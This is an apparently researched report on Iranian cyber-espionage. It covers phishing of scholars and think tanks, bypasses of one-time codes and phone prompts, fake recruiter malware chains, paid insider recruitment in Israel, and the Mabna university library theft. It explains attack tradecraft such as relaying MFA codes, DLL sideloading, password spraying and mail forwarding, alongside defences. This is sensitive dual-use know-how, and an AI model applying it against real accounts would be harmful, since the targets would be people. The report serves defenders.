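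By 2024 the group was running many such campaigns at once, and over six months Google disrupted more than 50 that misused its website service. Between February and July that year, about 60 per cent of the group's known targeting was in the United States and Israel. In May and June the group went after the private email accounts of roughly a dozen people connected with Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Google blocked many of these attempts, but the group got into the Gmail account of a prominent political consultant in the same period as the breach of Trump's campaign.

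Check Point found that in mid-June 2025, as Israel and Iran went to war, the group began writing to computer science professors at leading Israeli universities and to well-known security experts. The operators used email and WhatsApp and posed as invented employees of cybersecurity companies. One message came from "Sarah Novominski", but the email account spelled the name differently, and some recipients noticed. Another target wanted to use a genuine Google Meet link for a video call, but the operators kept insisting on their own link.

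Since January 2025 the group had registered more than 130 web addresses for this phishing. Check Point published no count of stolen accounts for the June campaign, though it notes that similar fake invitations had compromised Israeli journalists. The targets' accounts would have been valuable because a security expert's mailbox can contain details of unfixed flaws, and a professor's can lead to former students throughout the Israeli technology industry. The campaign also shows that the group is willing to target people who know how phishing works.

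In the summer of 2025, a think-tank phishing campaign combined methods typical of both Iranian services. It began with an email about economic strain and unrest in Iran. The email went to more than 20 experts in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UNK_SmudgedSerpent Targets Academics With Political Lures*. The senders posed as foreign-policy figures from the Brookings Institution and the Washington Institute. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of their links appeared to offer Microsoft Teams but installed a commercial remote-support program.

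In February 2026 Charming Kitten posed as the research director of the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, and invited an American think-tank expert to a roundtable on air defence in the Middle East. The group used a free email account and first wrote to the expert's private address. The first attachment was a harmless proposal stored on OneDrive. After the war began, the operators brought more people into the exchange through their work addresses, and the next link led to a fake OneDrive login page. Proofpoint knew of no other campaign by an established Iranian group in the war's first days. The government had cut almost all of Iran's internet traffic by then, so the operators either had a connection exempt from the shutdown or were working from another country.

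Phishing of individuals has continued since, though it is less clear who is behind each case. In August 2026, Iranian operatives posed as Israeli police and tried to get Israeli journalists to open malicious links, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran's New Target* (2026), which cites the broadcaster i24NEWS.

It is hard to say how often this works. Microsoft reported in 2019 that over 30 days the group had attacked 241 email accounts and got into four, a success rate below 2 per cent. The group has kept developing its phishing software since then, so the rate may be higher now. In January 2026 a WhatsApp campaign of uncertain origin caught dozens of people across the Middle East, including a Lebanese cabinet minister. The journalist Whittaker discovered this because the attackers had left their victims' data exposed. CTech's *Iran expands digital offensive against Israeli leadership* reports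 that Israel's security agencies counted hundreds of Iranian attempts on senior figures in government, defence, the media and academia in a single year. Attempts are much easier to count than successes, however. A low success rate would still suit the operators, because they may need only a few mailboxes belonging to the right people.

### Which second factors stop the attack

In 2020 researchers at IBM found training videos in which the group's operators seemed able to do little about multi-factor authentication. In later intrusions, the group got past several kinds of it. The table shows what is known about each common type.

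| Second factor | How the operators get past it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | The target types it into the false page | Probably worked in one intrusion that Rozmann and colleagues investigated |
| Code from an email or an authenticator app | The same way | Check Point Research found screens for both in the group's software |
| Prompt on a phone | The operators start a real login and the target approves it | Worked in another intrusion described by Rozmann and colleagues |
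| One-time recovery code | The target types it into the false page | Google Threat Analysis Group found that the group's software accepts it |
| Hardware key or passkey | No known way through a false login page | Not among the methods that Google and Check Point list |

These methods sometimes fail. In the intrusion where the phone prompt succeeded, the operators had first tried and failed to collect a code with a fake page for Duo, a popular login service. But all the factors in the first four rows share a weakness, because they prove that the right person is taking part in a login but depend on that person to notice that she is on the wrong site.

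With a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer or is tapped against a phone, she no longer has to make that judgement. When she registers the key with a site, it creates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. At each login the site sends a random challenge, and the browser passes the key the site's web address. The key signs the challenge with the secret number for that address, and the site checks the signature with the number it holds.

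On a false page, the browser gives the security key the false address. The key has no secret number for that address, so it cannot sign a response. Forwarding the real site's challenge does not help the operators, because the signed response also contains the address, and the real site would reject a response with the wrong one. The operators also cannot persuade the target to read out the secret number, because she has never seen it. Passkeys work the same way, except that a phone, computer or password manager stores the secret number. Paubox, another email-security company, recommends both security keys and passkeys for people at high risk.

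A hardware key protects only the login. If the account still accepts a texted code as a backup, the operators can ask the victim for it. App passwords also bypass the key, so Google's free Advanced Protection Program, meant for people such as journalists and campaign staff, revokes and disables them in Gmail. Malware is a more serious gap. One of APT42's own programs copies the browser's session cookies, the small files that show a site that the user has already logged in. An attacker who has one can get back into the account even after the victim changes her password, so she also has to end all open sessions.

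Attackers have also used phishing messages about passkeys to break into Microsoft cloud accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026), which does not link the attacks to Iran. Still, for a scholar whose main danger is a false login page, a hardware key with the weaker backup login methods switched off is probably the most useful single precaution. People who trusted the SOAS radio site would still have typed in their passwords, but the operators could not have logged in with them.

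### What Iran does with the stolen material

Some of the phishing is ordinary political intelligence gathering. The files the operators looked for in 2022 and 2023 would help an Iranian official guess what Western governments and their advisers were planning. Proofpoint says the group's targets have insight into American nuclear negotiations and Iranian dissident movements.

Attackers also use stolen mailboxes to find their next targets. Mandiant found that the group used stolen logins to target the employers, colleagues and relatives of its first victims, according to a summary by CyberMaterial. In September 2025, Israel's National Digital Agency detected a campaign that approached senior officials and their families, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Relatives usually have weaker security, and their private messages can make a later approach to the official more convincing.

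A compromised account may do the most harm to people other than its owner. The IRGC's Intelligence Organization is responsible for countering political subversion and supporting the arrest of Iranian dual nationals, according to an Israeli research centre cited by Proofpoint. A scholar in London may lose only her privacy, but her messages can reveal that someone in Tehran has been talking to her. The group also spies on such people directly. Mandiant's *APT42* (2022) describes phone malware that tracks a victim's location, records calls and copies whole inboxes of text messages. Servers tied to the group had been used for this kind of surveillance since at least late 2015, and the targets included activists inside Iran.

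The September 2026 warning about CHOSEN BRICK draws the strongest link between hacking and physical danger, though it names no group. The operators build rapport over a messaging app, often posing as someone the target already knows, and then send a file disguised as familiar software. *Iranian cyber spies used fake MRI scan results* (Martin, 2026) describes one case in which the file posed as an MRI scan of a slipped disc. The malware can copy emails and chats, capture the screen and switch on the microphone. The operators can use this material to work out whom the victim meets, where and when.

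Personal details of some victims later appeared on pro-Iranian leak sites. The three governments also say that Iranian intelligence has plotted to kidnap or kill people abroad whom it regards as enemies, but they do not link any particular plot to data from a particular computer. Israeli agencies say the attempts to break into private Google, Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are meant to advance terrorism as well as espionage, JNS reports. In June 2025, a WhatsApp message proposed meeting a target in Tel Aviv. Check Point thought the offer might simply have been meant to get the target to agree quickly to a video call, but it could not rule out a plan that went beyond hacking.

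Open threats against named people have come mainly from Handala, the intelligence ministry's persona. In December 2025 it claimed to have left a bouquet in an Israeli nuclear scientist's car, according to Israel Hayom (2025). It also published profiles of 14 people who, it said, developed drones for Israel, and offered a reward. The only evidence for the bouquet is Handala's own pictures, and nobody has shown that the names came from phishing. But making such a threat takes little more than a person's name, workplace and daily routine, which are among the easiest things to learn from their email.

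## Fake recruiters and insiders in technology companies

Iranian hackers lure engineers with fake job offers, much as they lure scholars with fake conference invitations. Nimbus Manticore, an IRGC-linked group that spies mostly on aerospace, defence and telecoms companies, usually gets in with fake job offers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the group Screening Serpens. An employee who falls for an offer unknowingly gives Iran her access to the company's systems. Iranian intelligence also looks for people who will help knowingly, usually for money, and companies need partly different defences against them.

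### How a false job offer works

Nextron Systems' *Detecting Nimbus Manticore and their sideloading infection chains* (2026) traces one intrusion from the recruiter's first message. A headhunter with a verified LinkedIn profile wrote to an employee about a job at Ebix with a $200,000 salary. Ebix is a real company that sells software to insurers and banks, and it had no part in the scheme. The headhunter sent a PDF with Ebix's branding that listed the job's duties, qualifications and benefits.

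He then directed the target to a fake careers site, whose web address was ten days old when Nextron investigated. The group had built similar sites before, in the names of Boeing, Airbus, Rheinmetall and flydubai, according to Check Point Research's *Nimbus Manticore Deploys New Malware Targeting Europe* (2025). Each target gets a personal link and login, which makes the process look confidential and lets the operators see who has arrived. The login also hides the malware from security researchers, because the site offers no download without a valid one.

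Once the target had signed in, the site prompted them to install a two-factor authentication app "for additional security". The download contained three files, two of them hidden. The visible one was a genuine Microsoft program under a new name. It still carried Microsoft's digital signature, which made security software less likely to stop it. One hidden file changed the program's settings so that it loaded the other, which contained the attackers' code. The app also produced working one-time codes, so the target had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

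The malware then set itself to start at every login and contacted servers that the group rented in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where much ordinary company traffic also goes. The operators could control the machine remotely and copy files from it. If the machine belongs to the employer, the operators have a foothold inside the company. A job offer suits this purpose well, because someone who is thinking of leaving is unlikely to ask the employer's security department whether the application file is safe.

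### From a long friendship to a timed coding test

Operators using an earlier Iranian persona took much longer to send malware. Proofpoint's *I Knew You Were Trouble* describes how they spent years posing as a woman called "Marcella Flores" to an employee of an aerospace defence contractor. In June 2021 they emailed him malware designed to survey his computer and send out what it found. The operators belonged to Tortoiseshell, which may be the same group as Nimbus Manticore. Someone posing as a recruiter can send a target software within days, because recruiters have more natural reasons to do so than online friends.

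Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) divides the group's activity around the war into three waves. In February 2026, before the first strikes, the operators sent fake job offers to staff at software and aviation companies, with targets in Saudi Arabia and Australia. In March they impersonated an American airline. Unit 42 found a package from that wave containing several job descriptions, including a numbered one for a senior software engineer. The package also contained a second archive, "Hiring Portal", which held the malware. Opening it displayed a false message that the program could not reach a survey server, so an applicant would probably blame the airline's website.

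The March operators also used video meetings. Someone, apparently in Israel, received several genuine meeting links, then one to a fake meeting page. Its join button downloaded the malware together with the real Zoom installer, which ran normally while the malware took over the scheduled task that Zoom uses for its updates. In April, after the ceasefire, the group tried a method that needed no recruiter. It built a fake download page for SQL Developer, a database tool, and got the page ranked high on Bing and DuckDuckGo. Anyone who searched for the tool could be infected, so the operators had less control over whom they infected.

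The targets are less certain. Unit 42 worked out their countries largely from the records of VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, and whoever uploads a file may not be the person who received it. Lyngaas reports in *Iranian hackers are targeting aviation, oil and gas companies in espionage scheme* that Unit 42's researchers told CNN they did not believe the hackers had breached any of the aviation, oil or gas companies in the campaign. The researchers said the hackers had breached some other targets, but would not name them. Software engineers are attractive targets because they often have deep access to company networks. An airline's systems could show who is flying to the Middle East, and Iranian hackers have used airlines before to track dissidents abroad.

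By September the group had adapted the offer for programmers. Kaspersky, a Russian security company that calls the group Mirage Kitten, found its malware on computers in Afghanistan, Egypt and Ethiopia. A supposed recruiter asked candidates to repair a small web application as a skills test. The instructions allowed three hours, forbade AI assistants and told candidates to leave one file alone because it had no bugs, but the attackers had altered that file. Kaspersky points out that an AI assistant asked to check the project would probably have flagged it, though many honest employers also ban AI in such tests. In another version the recruiter supplied a six-digit code that expired quickly, which added pressure and let the operators control who could open the test. The malware started before the candidate typed anything, but a correct code started a second copy and made the malware try to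 install itself permanently.

One variant could also hide in a programmer's tools. It could install a fake extension called "GitHub Copilot Helper" in a popular code editor, or add itself to the small scripts that run when a programmer updates a project, so an ordinary cleanup of the computer might miss it. The group's targets have stayed fairly consistent. The Record's *Iranian cyber spies target aviation, fintech developers with new malware* lists aviation, aerospace and financial technology as the group's main interests in the September campaign.

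An infected engineer's laptop is usually only the start of an intrusion, so a company that finds one needs to search well beyond it. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes what Mandiant found when it investigated the group's intrusions at aerospace, aviation and defence companies from mid-2024. The operators searched compromised mailboxes for real password-reset requests, then copied their style to deceive IT administrators. They installed a tool that took regular screenshots on the computers of people who handled sensitive data or had wide access. They also left backdoors that stayed almost silent for months, and used these to return after the victim thought it had removed the intruders.

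### Small paid tasks in Israel

Iranian intelligence also recruits knowing helpers online, and Israeli prosecutions give the most detailed public account of how it does so. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* covers an indictment, filed on 6 December 2026, of five people in their late teens and early twenties. Prosecutors allege that an acquaintance in Ukraine offered one of them, David Topuzov, work watching people suspected of theft or infidelity, and that a handler on Telegram then sent assignments. They also allege that Topuzov brought in a soldier, who brought in two more people.

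One assignment was to find a security researcher who specialises in Iran. Topuzov and his girlfriend, both university students, allegedly received the researcher's photograph and filmed the apartment building for the handler. Topuzov got $400 in cryptocurrency, and the handler promised the couple another $3,000 if they located the researcher. Other tasks included filming a naval base and burying two bags of chlorine. The recruits refused some requests. By then, at least some of them understood who they were working for. When one remarked that a request to photograph an airport was clearly Iranian espionage, another allegedly replied that they should ask for more money.

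The first tasks are often trivial. *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran*, New Lines Magazine's summary of a *Haaretz* investigation, reports that one young man had to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another person had to film a hotel lobby. Those who agree are later offered larger sums for more dangerous work, according to Ynetnews' *How Iran built a spy ring in Israel*. A harmless errand shows the handler who follows instructions, and the payment makes the next request harder to refuse or report. Crissy (2026), in *Iran's Israeli spy network*, lists allegations that recruits went on to arson and several assassination plots, including one in which seven young men from Jerusalem were to kill a nuclear scientist and a mayor.

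Payments varied widely. Most recruits got no more than a few hundred dollars, according to New Lines Magazine. International Business Times UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* reports that a 14-year-old received about $1,170. At the top of the range, a network of seven people reportedly earned about $300,000, while a reservist in an Iron Dome air-defence unit got $1,000, according to Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran*. The handlers evidently did not base payments on the value of a recruit's access.

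The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, said it thwarted 120 Iranian espionage incidents in 2025 and that attempts to recruit Israelis had risen by 400 per cent in a year. Prosecutors indicted 25 people for spying for Iran that year. The Hebrew article *שמעתם עליהם כשנעצרו בחשד לריגול בשירות איראן. מה קרה להם מאז*, on the news site Mako (Shalev, 2026), reports that by October 2026 the police had arrested close to 100 Israelis over two years, but courts had sentenced only eight, mostly for contact with a foreign agent, a lesser offence than espionage. The longest sentence was thirteen and a half years, under a plea bargain. Because there have been so few verdicts, most public information about the method still comes from prosecutors.

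Iran seems to have gained little from this effort. According to New Lines Magazine, none of the detainees had access to classified information, although that is hard to reconcile with the case of the Iron Dome reservist. The recruits did not kill any of the senior officials Iran most wanted dead. The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy* judges the effort far smaller and less successful than Israel's spying inside Iran. But handlers can keep recruiting despite many failures, because they work from abroad and pay in hundreds of dollars. For a technology company, the tasks matter more than the recruits' poor access, because a cleaner or junior employee can photograph a badge or a server room as easily as a hotel lobby.

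### Monica Witt

Monica Witt had much better access than the Israeli recruits. She was an American counter-intelligence specialist who learned Farsi in the US Air Force, left it in 2008 and worked as a defence contractor until 2010. In 2012 she attended a conference in Iran that promoted anti-American propaganda. The FBI warned her in May of that year that Iranian intelligence might try to recruit her. In August 2013 she moved to Iran, where officials gave her housing and computer equipment.

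The US indictment of Monica Witt in February 2019 alleges that she revealed the code name and purpose of a secret defence programme and the identity of an American intelligence officer, and that she researched her former colleagues and compiled files on them for the Iranian government. Prosecutors charged four Iranians with trying to hack those colleagues on the IRGC's behalf in 2014 and 2015. They allegedly created a Facebook account in the name of a real intelligence employee and used it to befriend that person's co-workers. In one message, another persona asked the recipient to turn off her antivirus software to open a photo album.

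Witt had lost her official access years before she reached Tehran, but she still knew who worked where and whom they trusted. Companies cannot revoke such knowledge when an employee leaves. Her knowledge made her useful to hackers, who otherwise have to piece together these relationships from LinkedIn.

### The Google processor case

On 19 February 2026 the FBI arrested three engineers in San Jose, California: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. In *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California accuses them of taking trade secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. Both sisters had worked at Google before they moved to another technology company, and Khosravi worked at a third. Bloomberg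 Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that all three are Iranian nationals and that the Google material concerned Tensor, the processor in the company's Pixel phones.

While at Google, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent hundreds of files to a messaging platform, into channels named after herself, her sister Soroor and Khosravi. Soroor allegedly sent more, and copies later reached all three people's personal devices and the work computers that other employers had given Soroor and Khosravi. Google's internal monitoring detected Samaneh's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed an affidavit stating that she had shared nothing confidential outside Google.

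After that, prosecutors say, the couple photographed hundreds of screens of confidential material over several months, which leaves no record of a file transfer. The night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 pictures of Khosravi's work screen, and a device linked to her opened them while she was in Iran.

The three face 14 counts, which cover conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction. Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison, and the obstruction count up to twenty. Prosecutors did not allege in their announcement that the Iranian state directed the theft. They used the ordinary trade-secrets law and did not charge the separate offence of economic espionage, which covers theft meant to benefit a foreign government. Opening files in Iran is consistent with passing them to the state, but also with engineers looking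 at useful work during a family visit. The defendants are presumed innocent, and the case is poor evidence of how Iranian intelligence works unless more emerges at trial.

### Suspicion by nationality

After a case like this, some managers will want to watch their Iranian-born staff more closely. They have some reason to, because Iran can more easily put pressure on people whose parents or siblings still live there than on other employees, so the risk per person may well be higher.

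But the proportion of Iranian-born employees who spy would still be tiny, so nationality does not work as a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology companies employ 20,000 people born in Iran and that ten of them steal for the Iranian state. Suspecting the whole group would mean suspecting 1,999 innocent people for every spy. An investigation that caught eight of the ten and wrongly accused only one in a hundred innocent people would still make about 200 false accusations, so 96 per cent of the accused would be innocent. Such accusations can end careers even when they are shown to be unfounded. In January 2021 the FBI arrested Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineering professor at MIT, over his links to China, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The following month the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, the programme behind such cases, and conceded that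 it had created a harmful perception of bias.

A nationality test would also miss most of the people in this section. Witt was American. The Israelis whom Shalev describes include seminary students, soldiers, a Bedouin teacher, immigrants from the former Soviet Union and a 13-year-old boy. Fake recruiters choose their targets by job, so a victim can come from anywhere. Many Iranians abroad left because of the government that is now suspected of controlling them. If Tehran threatens an engineer's mother, the employer needs to hear about it quickly, but the engineer is much less likely to tell a security department that already treats her as a suspect.

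Under American export law, companies may need a licence before they show controlled technology to an Iranian citizen who is not a permanent resident of the United States. The rule applies to specific technology and is not a judgement of anyone's honesty, so it does not justify closer surveillance of Iranian-born staff in general.

Several controls work without asking where anyone was born:

- **Narrow access.** Staff can open only the files their current work requires, whether these are processor designs or an AI company's model weights. This limits a thief, a bribed employee and a hacked laptop alike.
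- **Alerts on unusual copying.** Google's monitoring caught the alleged transfers this way. Such systems raise false alarms too, but each alarm concerns something a person did, which the company can check.
- **Limits on unknown software.** Nextron Systems recommends blocking newly registered web addresses and stopping programs from running out of download folders. Either measure could have interrupted the false Ebix application.
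- **A separate machine for outside code.** A programmer who runs a recruiter's test on an isolated computer exposes little if it contains malware.
- **Reporting without punishment.** Employees need to be able to report a strange job offer, a paid errand or a threat to a relative without admitting disloyalty.

Most monitoring does not detect someone photographing a screen. Companies can still limit what an insider is able to photograph by restricting access to documents, and records of who opened which document give investigators somewhere to start. Photographing screens is also slow, as the months of photography alleged in the Google case suggest, so a company has more time to notice.

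## The theft of research from universities

The largest known Iranian theft from universities mostly involved journals, theses and e-books that almost any student at those universities could already read. The engineers in the Google case, by contrast, allegedly copied secrets that few people at the company could open. American prosecutors blame the university theft on the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company that supplied foreign research to readers in Iran and also worked for the IRGC.

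### The company and its customers

Gholamreza Rafatnejad and Ehsan Mohammadi founded the Mabna Institute around 2013 to get foreign scientific material for Iranian universities and research organisations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* (2018). The company took hacking contracts from government bodies and private clients, but prosecutors allege that it ran its university campaign specifically for the IRGC. Rafatnejad dealt with the IRGC contact who paid for parts of the campaign, and Mohammadi managed the company's money.

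The grand jury charged nine men. Mostafa Sadeghi allegedly broke into more than 1,000 professors' accounts himself and taught Rafatnejad how to do it. Abuzar Gohari Moqadam was a professor in Iran. Abdollah Karima owned Falinoos, a company with contracts to sell academic material to several Iranian public universities, and hired Mabna to do some of the hacking. These are still allegations. US Attorney Berman said in his remarks announcing the case, *United States v. Gholamreza Rafatnejad*, that he believed all nine were in Iran, so a trial is unlikely.

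### From a colleague's email to a false library

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* describes how the hackers stole professors' passwords. They looked up a professor's research interests and publications, then emailed her posing as a professor at another university. The sender claimed to have read one of her recent articles and to be interested in several others, and included links to them. Some of the links led to a copy of her own university's login page, at a web address that closely resembled the real one, so that she would think the university had logged her out. If she typed her password, the hackers recorded it and used her account to download whatever the library gave her access to.

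*Silent Librarian* (2018), by the security company PhishLabs, describes a less personal version aimed at students as well as staff. The emails appeared to come from the university's own library and ended with its real contact details. At least a third carried the name of an invented librarian. The attackers often used "Sarah Miller", and used "Shinsuke Hamada" for a Japanese university. Since the start of 2017, 97 per cent of the emails had used one of three subject lines, including "Library Account".

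Crane Hassold, then at PhishLabs, began tracking the emails in December 2017. He called the group Silent Librarian because its fake pages imitated library logins. Most phishing of universities imitates the general login page. Proofpoint calls the group TA407, and the security company Secureworks calls it Cobalt Dickens. In *Testimony of Crane Hassold* (2018), he told Congress that Silent Librarian and Mabna were probably the same group. The two used very similar methods, and Sadeghi seemed to run a website that sold passwords from the attacks Hassold had tracked.

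### One account in twelve

Prosecutors counted more than 100,000 accounts targeted between 2013 and December 2017, about half of them at American universities. The shares in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Professors' accounts | Targeted | Compromised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 50,000 | 3,768 | 7.5% |
| Other countries | About 50,000 | 4,230 | 8.5% |
| Total | More than 100,000 | 7,998 | 8.0% |

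Both totals are minimums, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 8 per cent. That is still several times the rate of under 2 per cent that Microsoft reported for Charming Kitten in 2019, though the two are not strictly comparable, because Microsoft's covers 30 days and Mabna's more than four years. Mabna could also attack the same university repeatedly. PhishLabs found that it had attacked Monash University in Australia more than two dozen times since the beginning of 2017. Many university accounts also had no protection beyond a password.

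The victims were at 144 American universities and 176 universities in 21 other countries, although the indictment puts the foreign total at 175. The hackers stole an average of about 25 accounts per university, but a single account is enough to use a library. They probably needed spares, because universities close accounts used to download too much.

### How the material reached Iranian readers

Prosecutors allege that the hackers copied at least 31.5 terabytes of academic material to servers outside the United States, about four gigabytes for every compromised account. They say the hackers took the data and the passwords for the IRGC's benefit. The indictment does not describe how the hackers handed any of it over or what the IRGC did with it, whereas the commercial use of the material is much better documented.

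Karima regularly received stolen passwords from the others, and two websites sold the material and access that the passwords provided. Megapaper, which his company ran, sold copies of articles and books to customers that included Iranian public universities. Gigapaper sold customers the use of professors' accounts, through which they could search a foreign university's online library directly.

Hassold identified a third site, Uniaccount, as the one Sadeghi probably ran. It had been operating since at least early 2015, and its own counter showed more than a million visits. It sold single articles for 2,000 tomans, then about 60 US cents, and passwords for dozens of universities. Each password came with a one-month warranty, so if the university cut off the account, the buyer got another.

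### What the $3.4 billion measures

Prosecutors said the American universities had spent $3.4 billion to "procure and access" the stolen material, which Berman said the hackers got for free. News reports often describe this figure more loosely as the cost of the theft. Spread over 144 universities and about four and a half years, the sum comes to roughly $5 million per university per year, which looks like a large part of a research library's ordinary spending on journals and databases.

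The figure almost certainly overstates the loss. The universities kept their subscriptions, and their staff and students continued to use them. Adding up the universities' bills also counts a journal a hundred times if a hundred libraries subscribe to it. Prosecutors may have corrected for this, but the indictment does not show the calculation. Publishers may have lost some sales, but few people who paid 60 cents for an article would have paid the full price.

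Pricing the articles themselves gives a rough alternative estimate. If the hackers took only journal articles, averaging two megabytes each, 31.5 terabytes would hold about 16 million of them. These would cost between $400 million and $700 million at the $25 to $45 that publishers typically charge per article, but less than $10 million at Uniaccount's price. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whose price one uses. The file size is a guess, and smaller files would raise both figures.

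The $3.4 billion also leaves out some of the harm to universities. Hassold testified that some downloads were so large that whole universities lost access to journal databases. Universities also had to investigate and reset accounts. Still, Proofpoint's *Threat Actor Profile* went further than the prosecutors when it described the sum as intellectual property lost. Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026) pointed out that when prosecutors repeated the figure in August 2026, they again did not present all of it as a financial loss.

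### Password spraying against companies and agencies

The same people broke into companies by password spraying, which does not require them to correspond with the victim. They compiled lists of targets from employees' names and email addresses on the open internet, and the passwords they tried included common defaults.

The hackers got into accounts at 36 American companies and 11 in Europe. The American victims included 11 technology companies, three academic publishers and a biotechnology company. The hackers copied entire mailboxes, and in many cases they set the account to forward all new mail to them. Forwarding can continue after the employee changes her password, so a company that discovers a stolen account also has to check its forwarding settings. The hackers also used password spraying to get into the US Labor Department, two state governments, two United Nations bodies and the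 Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the transmission of electricity and gas between states.

The charges of August 2026 added eight defendants and raised the number of American victim companies to 42. The U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) links six of the 17 to the hacking of the television company HBO, including one who allegedly demanded about $6 million in Bitcoin from it. Three of the new defendants took part in intrusions at companies and at least two government bodies, partly by password spraying. The victims spent more than $20 million investigating and repairing these intrusions. This is far less than the $3.4 billion figure, but it measures money that victims actually spent because of the hacking.

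For a technology company, the password spraying is the more worrying part of the case because a mailbox, unlike a library, can hold product plans, contracts and passwords that colleagues have sent each other.

### Silent Librarian after the indictment

The charges of March 2018 had no visible deterrent effect. PhishLabs' *Silent Librarian University Attacks Continue Unabated in Days Following Indictment* reports 18 new attacks on 14 universities in less than two weeks, and Hassold had found 27 new phishing sites by 11 April. Paganini's *Iran-linked Silent Librarian APT targets universities again* (2020) describes a larger campaign in August 2018, with more than 300 fake pages for 76 universities in 14 countries. In July and August 2019 the group targeted more than 60 universities. Secureworks' *COBALT DICKENS Goes Back to School Again* reports that by then it had targeted at least 380 universities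 in over 30 countries.

The group's method changed only in its details. From early 2017 it regularly obtained free security certificates, which put a padlock next to a fake page's address. It used stolen accounts at one university to write to people at the next, so the emails came from genuine academic addresses. It had long disguised its links with link shorteners, and after Google closed its shortener in 2019, the group made more use of those that universities run for their staff. Its copies of login pages varied in quality. Proofpoint saw one that reproduced a university's current weather warning, while Secureworks found one from August 2019 based on a copy made in May 2017.

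The group returned for the 2020 academic year with fake pages for universities including Cambridge, Toronto and King's College London. ThreatDown's *Silent Librarian APT right on schedule for 20/21 academic year* reports that the group hosted some of these pages in Iran. Hosting them there makes the group easier to identify, but Western police cannot expect Iranian police to help take the sites down.

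In the 2019 campaign, the fake login page saved the victim's password to a file and sent her on to the real site. Secureworks did not describe any attempt to relay a login code before it expired, as Charming Kitten does. Even a code sent by text message would therefore probably still have stopped most of these attacks, and some universities introduced multi-factor authentication specifically because of them.

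The latest dated evidence of the group's activity in public reports appears to be from February and March 2021. Recorded Future's *Iran-Linked Threat Actor The MABNA Institute's Operations in 2020* (2021) describes traffic in those months between a server that hosted Megapaper and the networks of universities in Spain and Switzerland. The 2026 charges date the university campaign only "through at least December 2017". The group may have stopped, or changed its methods enough that nobody has connected any new attacks with the old ones. Security companies may also have lost interest in a group that steals journal articles.

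Mabna may not have carried out some of the later attacks. In December 2020 the security company RiskIQ described phishing very similar to Mabna's, but with few direct links to Iranian internet companies. Recorded Future also found a channel on the messaging service Telegram that sold university accounts and had no proven connection to Mabna. Others could have copied the group, because a false library page is easy to make and security companies had by then published detailed descriptions of its methods.

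### Sanctions and the demand for journals

Iranian scholars have difficulty getting foreign research. One Iranian download site told its customers that an article typically cost $25 to $45 and that sanctions made Visa and Mastercard payments impossible. Hassold told the Charleston City Paper that sanctions kept many Iranian universities out of databases that most American and western European universities can use. American law has long exempted published information from trade embargoes, so the main obstacles are probably payment and the caution of publishers and banks, not an outright ban on journals.

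Some Iranian universities treated the stolen material almost as an ordinary library service. Recorded Future found that at least four, including Ferdowsi and Tabriz, advertised Mabna's companies and websites, and that Tabriz had a form for students who wanted to use Megapaper through its library. Students who filled it in may not have known where the articles came from. The day after the American charges, Gohari Moqadam told Iran's official media that the charges were further proof of a "scientific apartheid" against the country.

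Sanctions explain only part of the demand. Articles cost $25 or more each, and many researchers in countries under no sanctions also use pirated copies, often from Sci-Hub, a website that gives them away. The Telegram channel that Recorded Future found had advertisements in English and accepted Amazon gift cards, which suggests that its operators sought customers outside Iran. Easier payments would probably shrink the Iranian market, but they would not end it.

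### How much of it was state espionage

The demand for journals would have supported a business like Mabna's without the IRGC's help, and Proofpoint calls the group financially motivated. But prosecutors allege that the IRGC paid for part of the university campaign, and the US Treasury said the IRGC had "outsourced cyber intrusions" to Mabna, according to The Iran Primer's *US Sanctions Iranian Hacking Network*. Both accounts can be true, since the same stolen password can be useful to a paying student and an intelligence officer. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Cyber Theft Campaign Targeting Computer Systems* describes hackers who worked only "sometimes" at the government's behest.

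There is little public evidence that the university campaign collected sensitive research. Hassold said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Watch Out for the Silent Librarian* (2021) that he had no direct evidence of it, though he thought the group had probably used the passwords for more than journals. Prosecutors accuse the hackers of copying whole mailboxes from companies and agencies, but the examples they give from universities are journals, theses, dissertations and e-books. Mabna had a commercial reason to leave the universities working normally, unlike the attackers who hit the Technion in Israel in 2023.

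The choice of targets is fairly weak evidence for the opposite view. Silent Librarian concentrated on leading research, technical and medical universities, and also targeted Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and the Electric Power Research Institute. But such places also have the best libraries, and Hassold did not report that the group had got into either the laboratory or the institute. Published work can also be useful to a weapons programme, and Iranian missile engineers have as much trouble paying for journals as Iranian doctors do.

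Universities should be more concerned about what else those passwords gave access to. At many universities one login covers the library, email and file storage, so someone who bought or stole it for the journals could also have read unpublished results, grant applications and reviews of other people's work. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened on any scale. A university could find out only by checking its login records to see what each stolen account was used to open, and records from 2013 to 2017 probably no longer exist.

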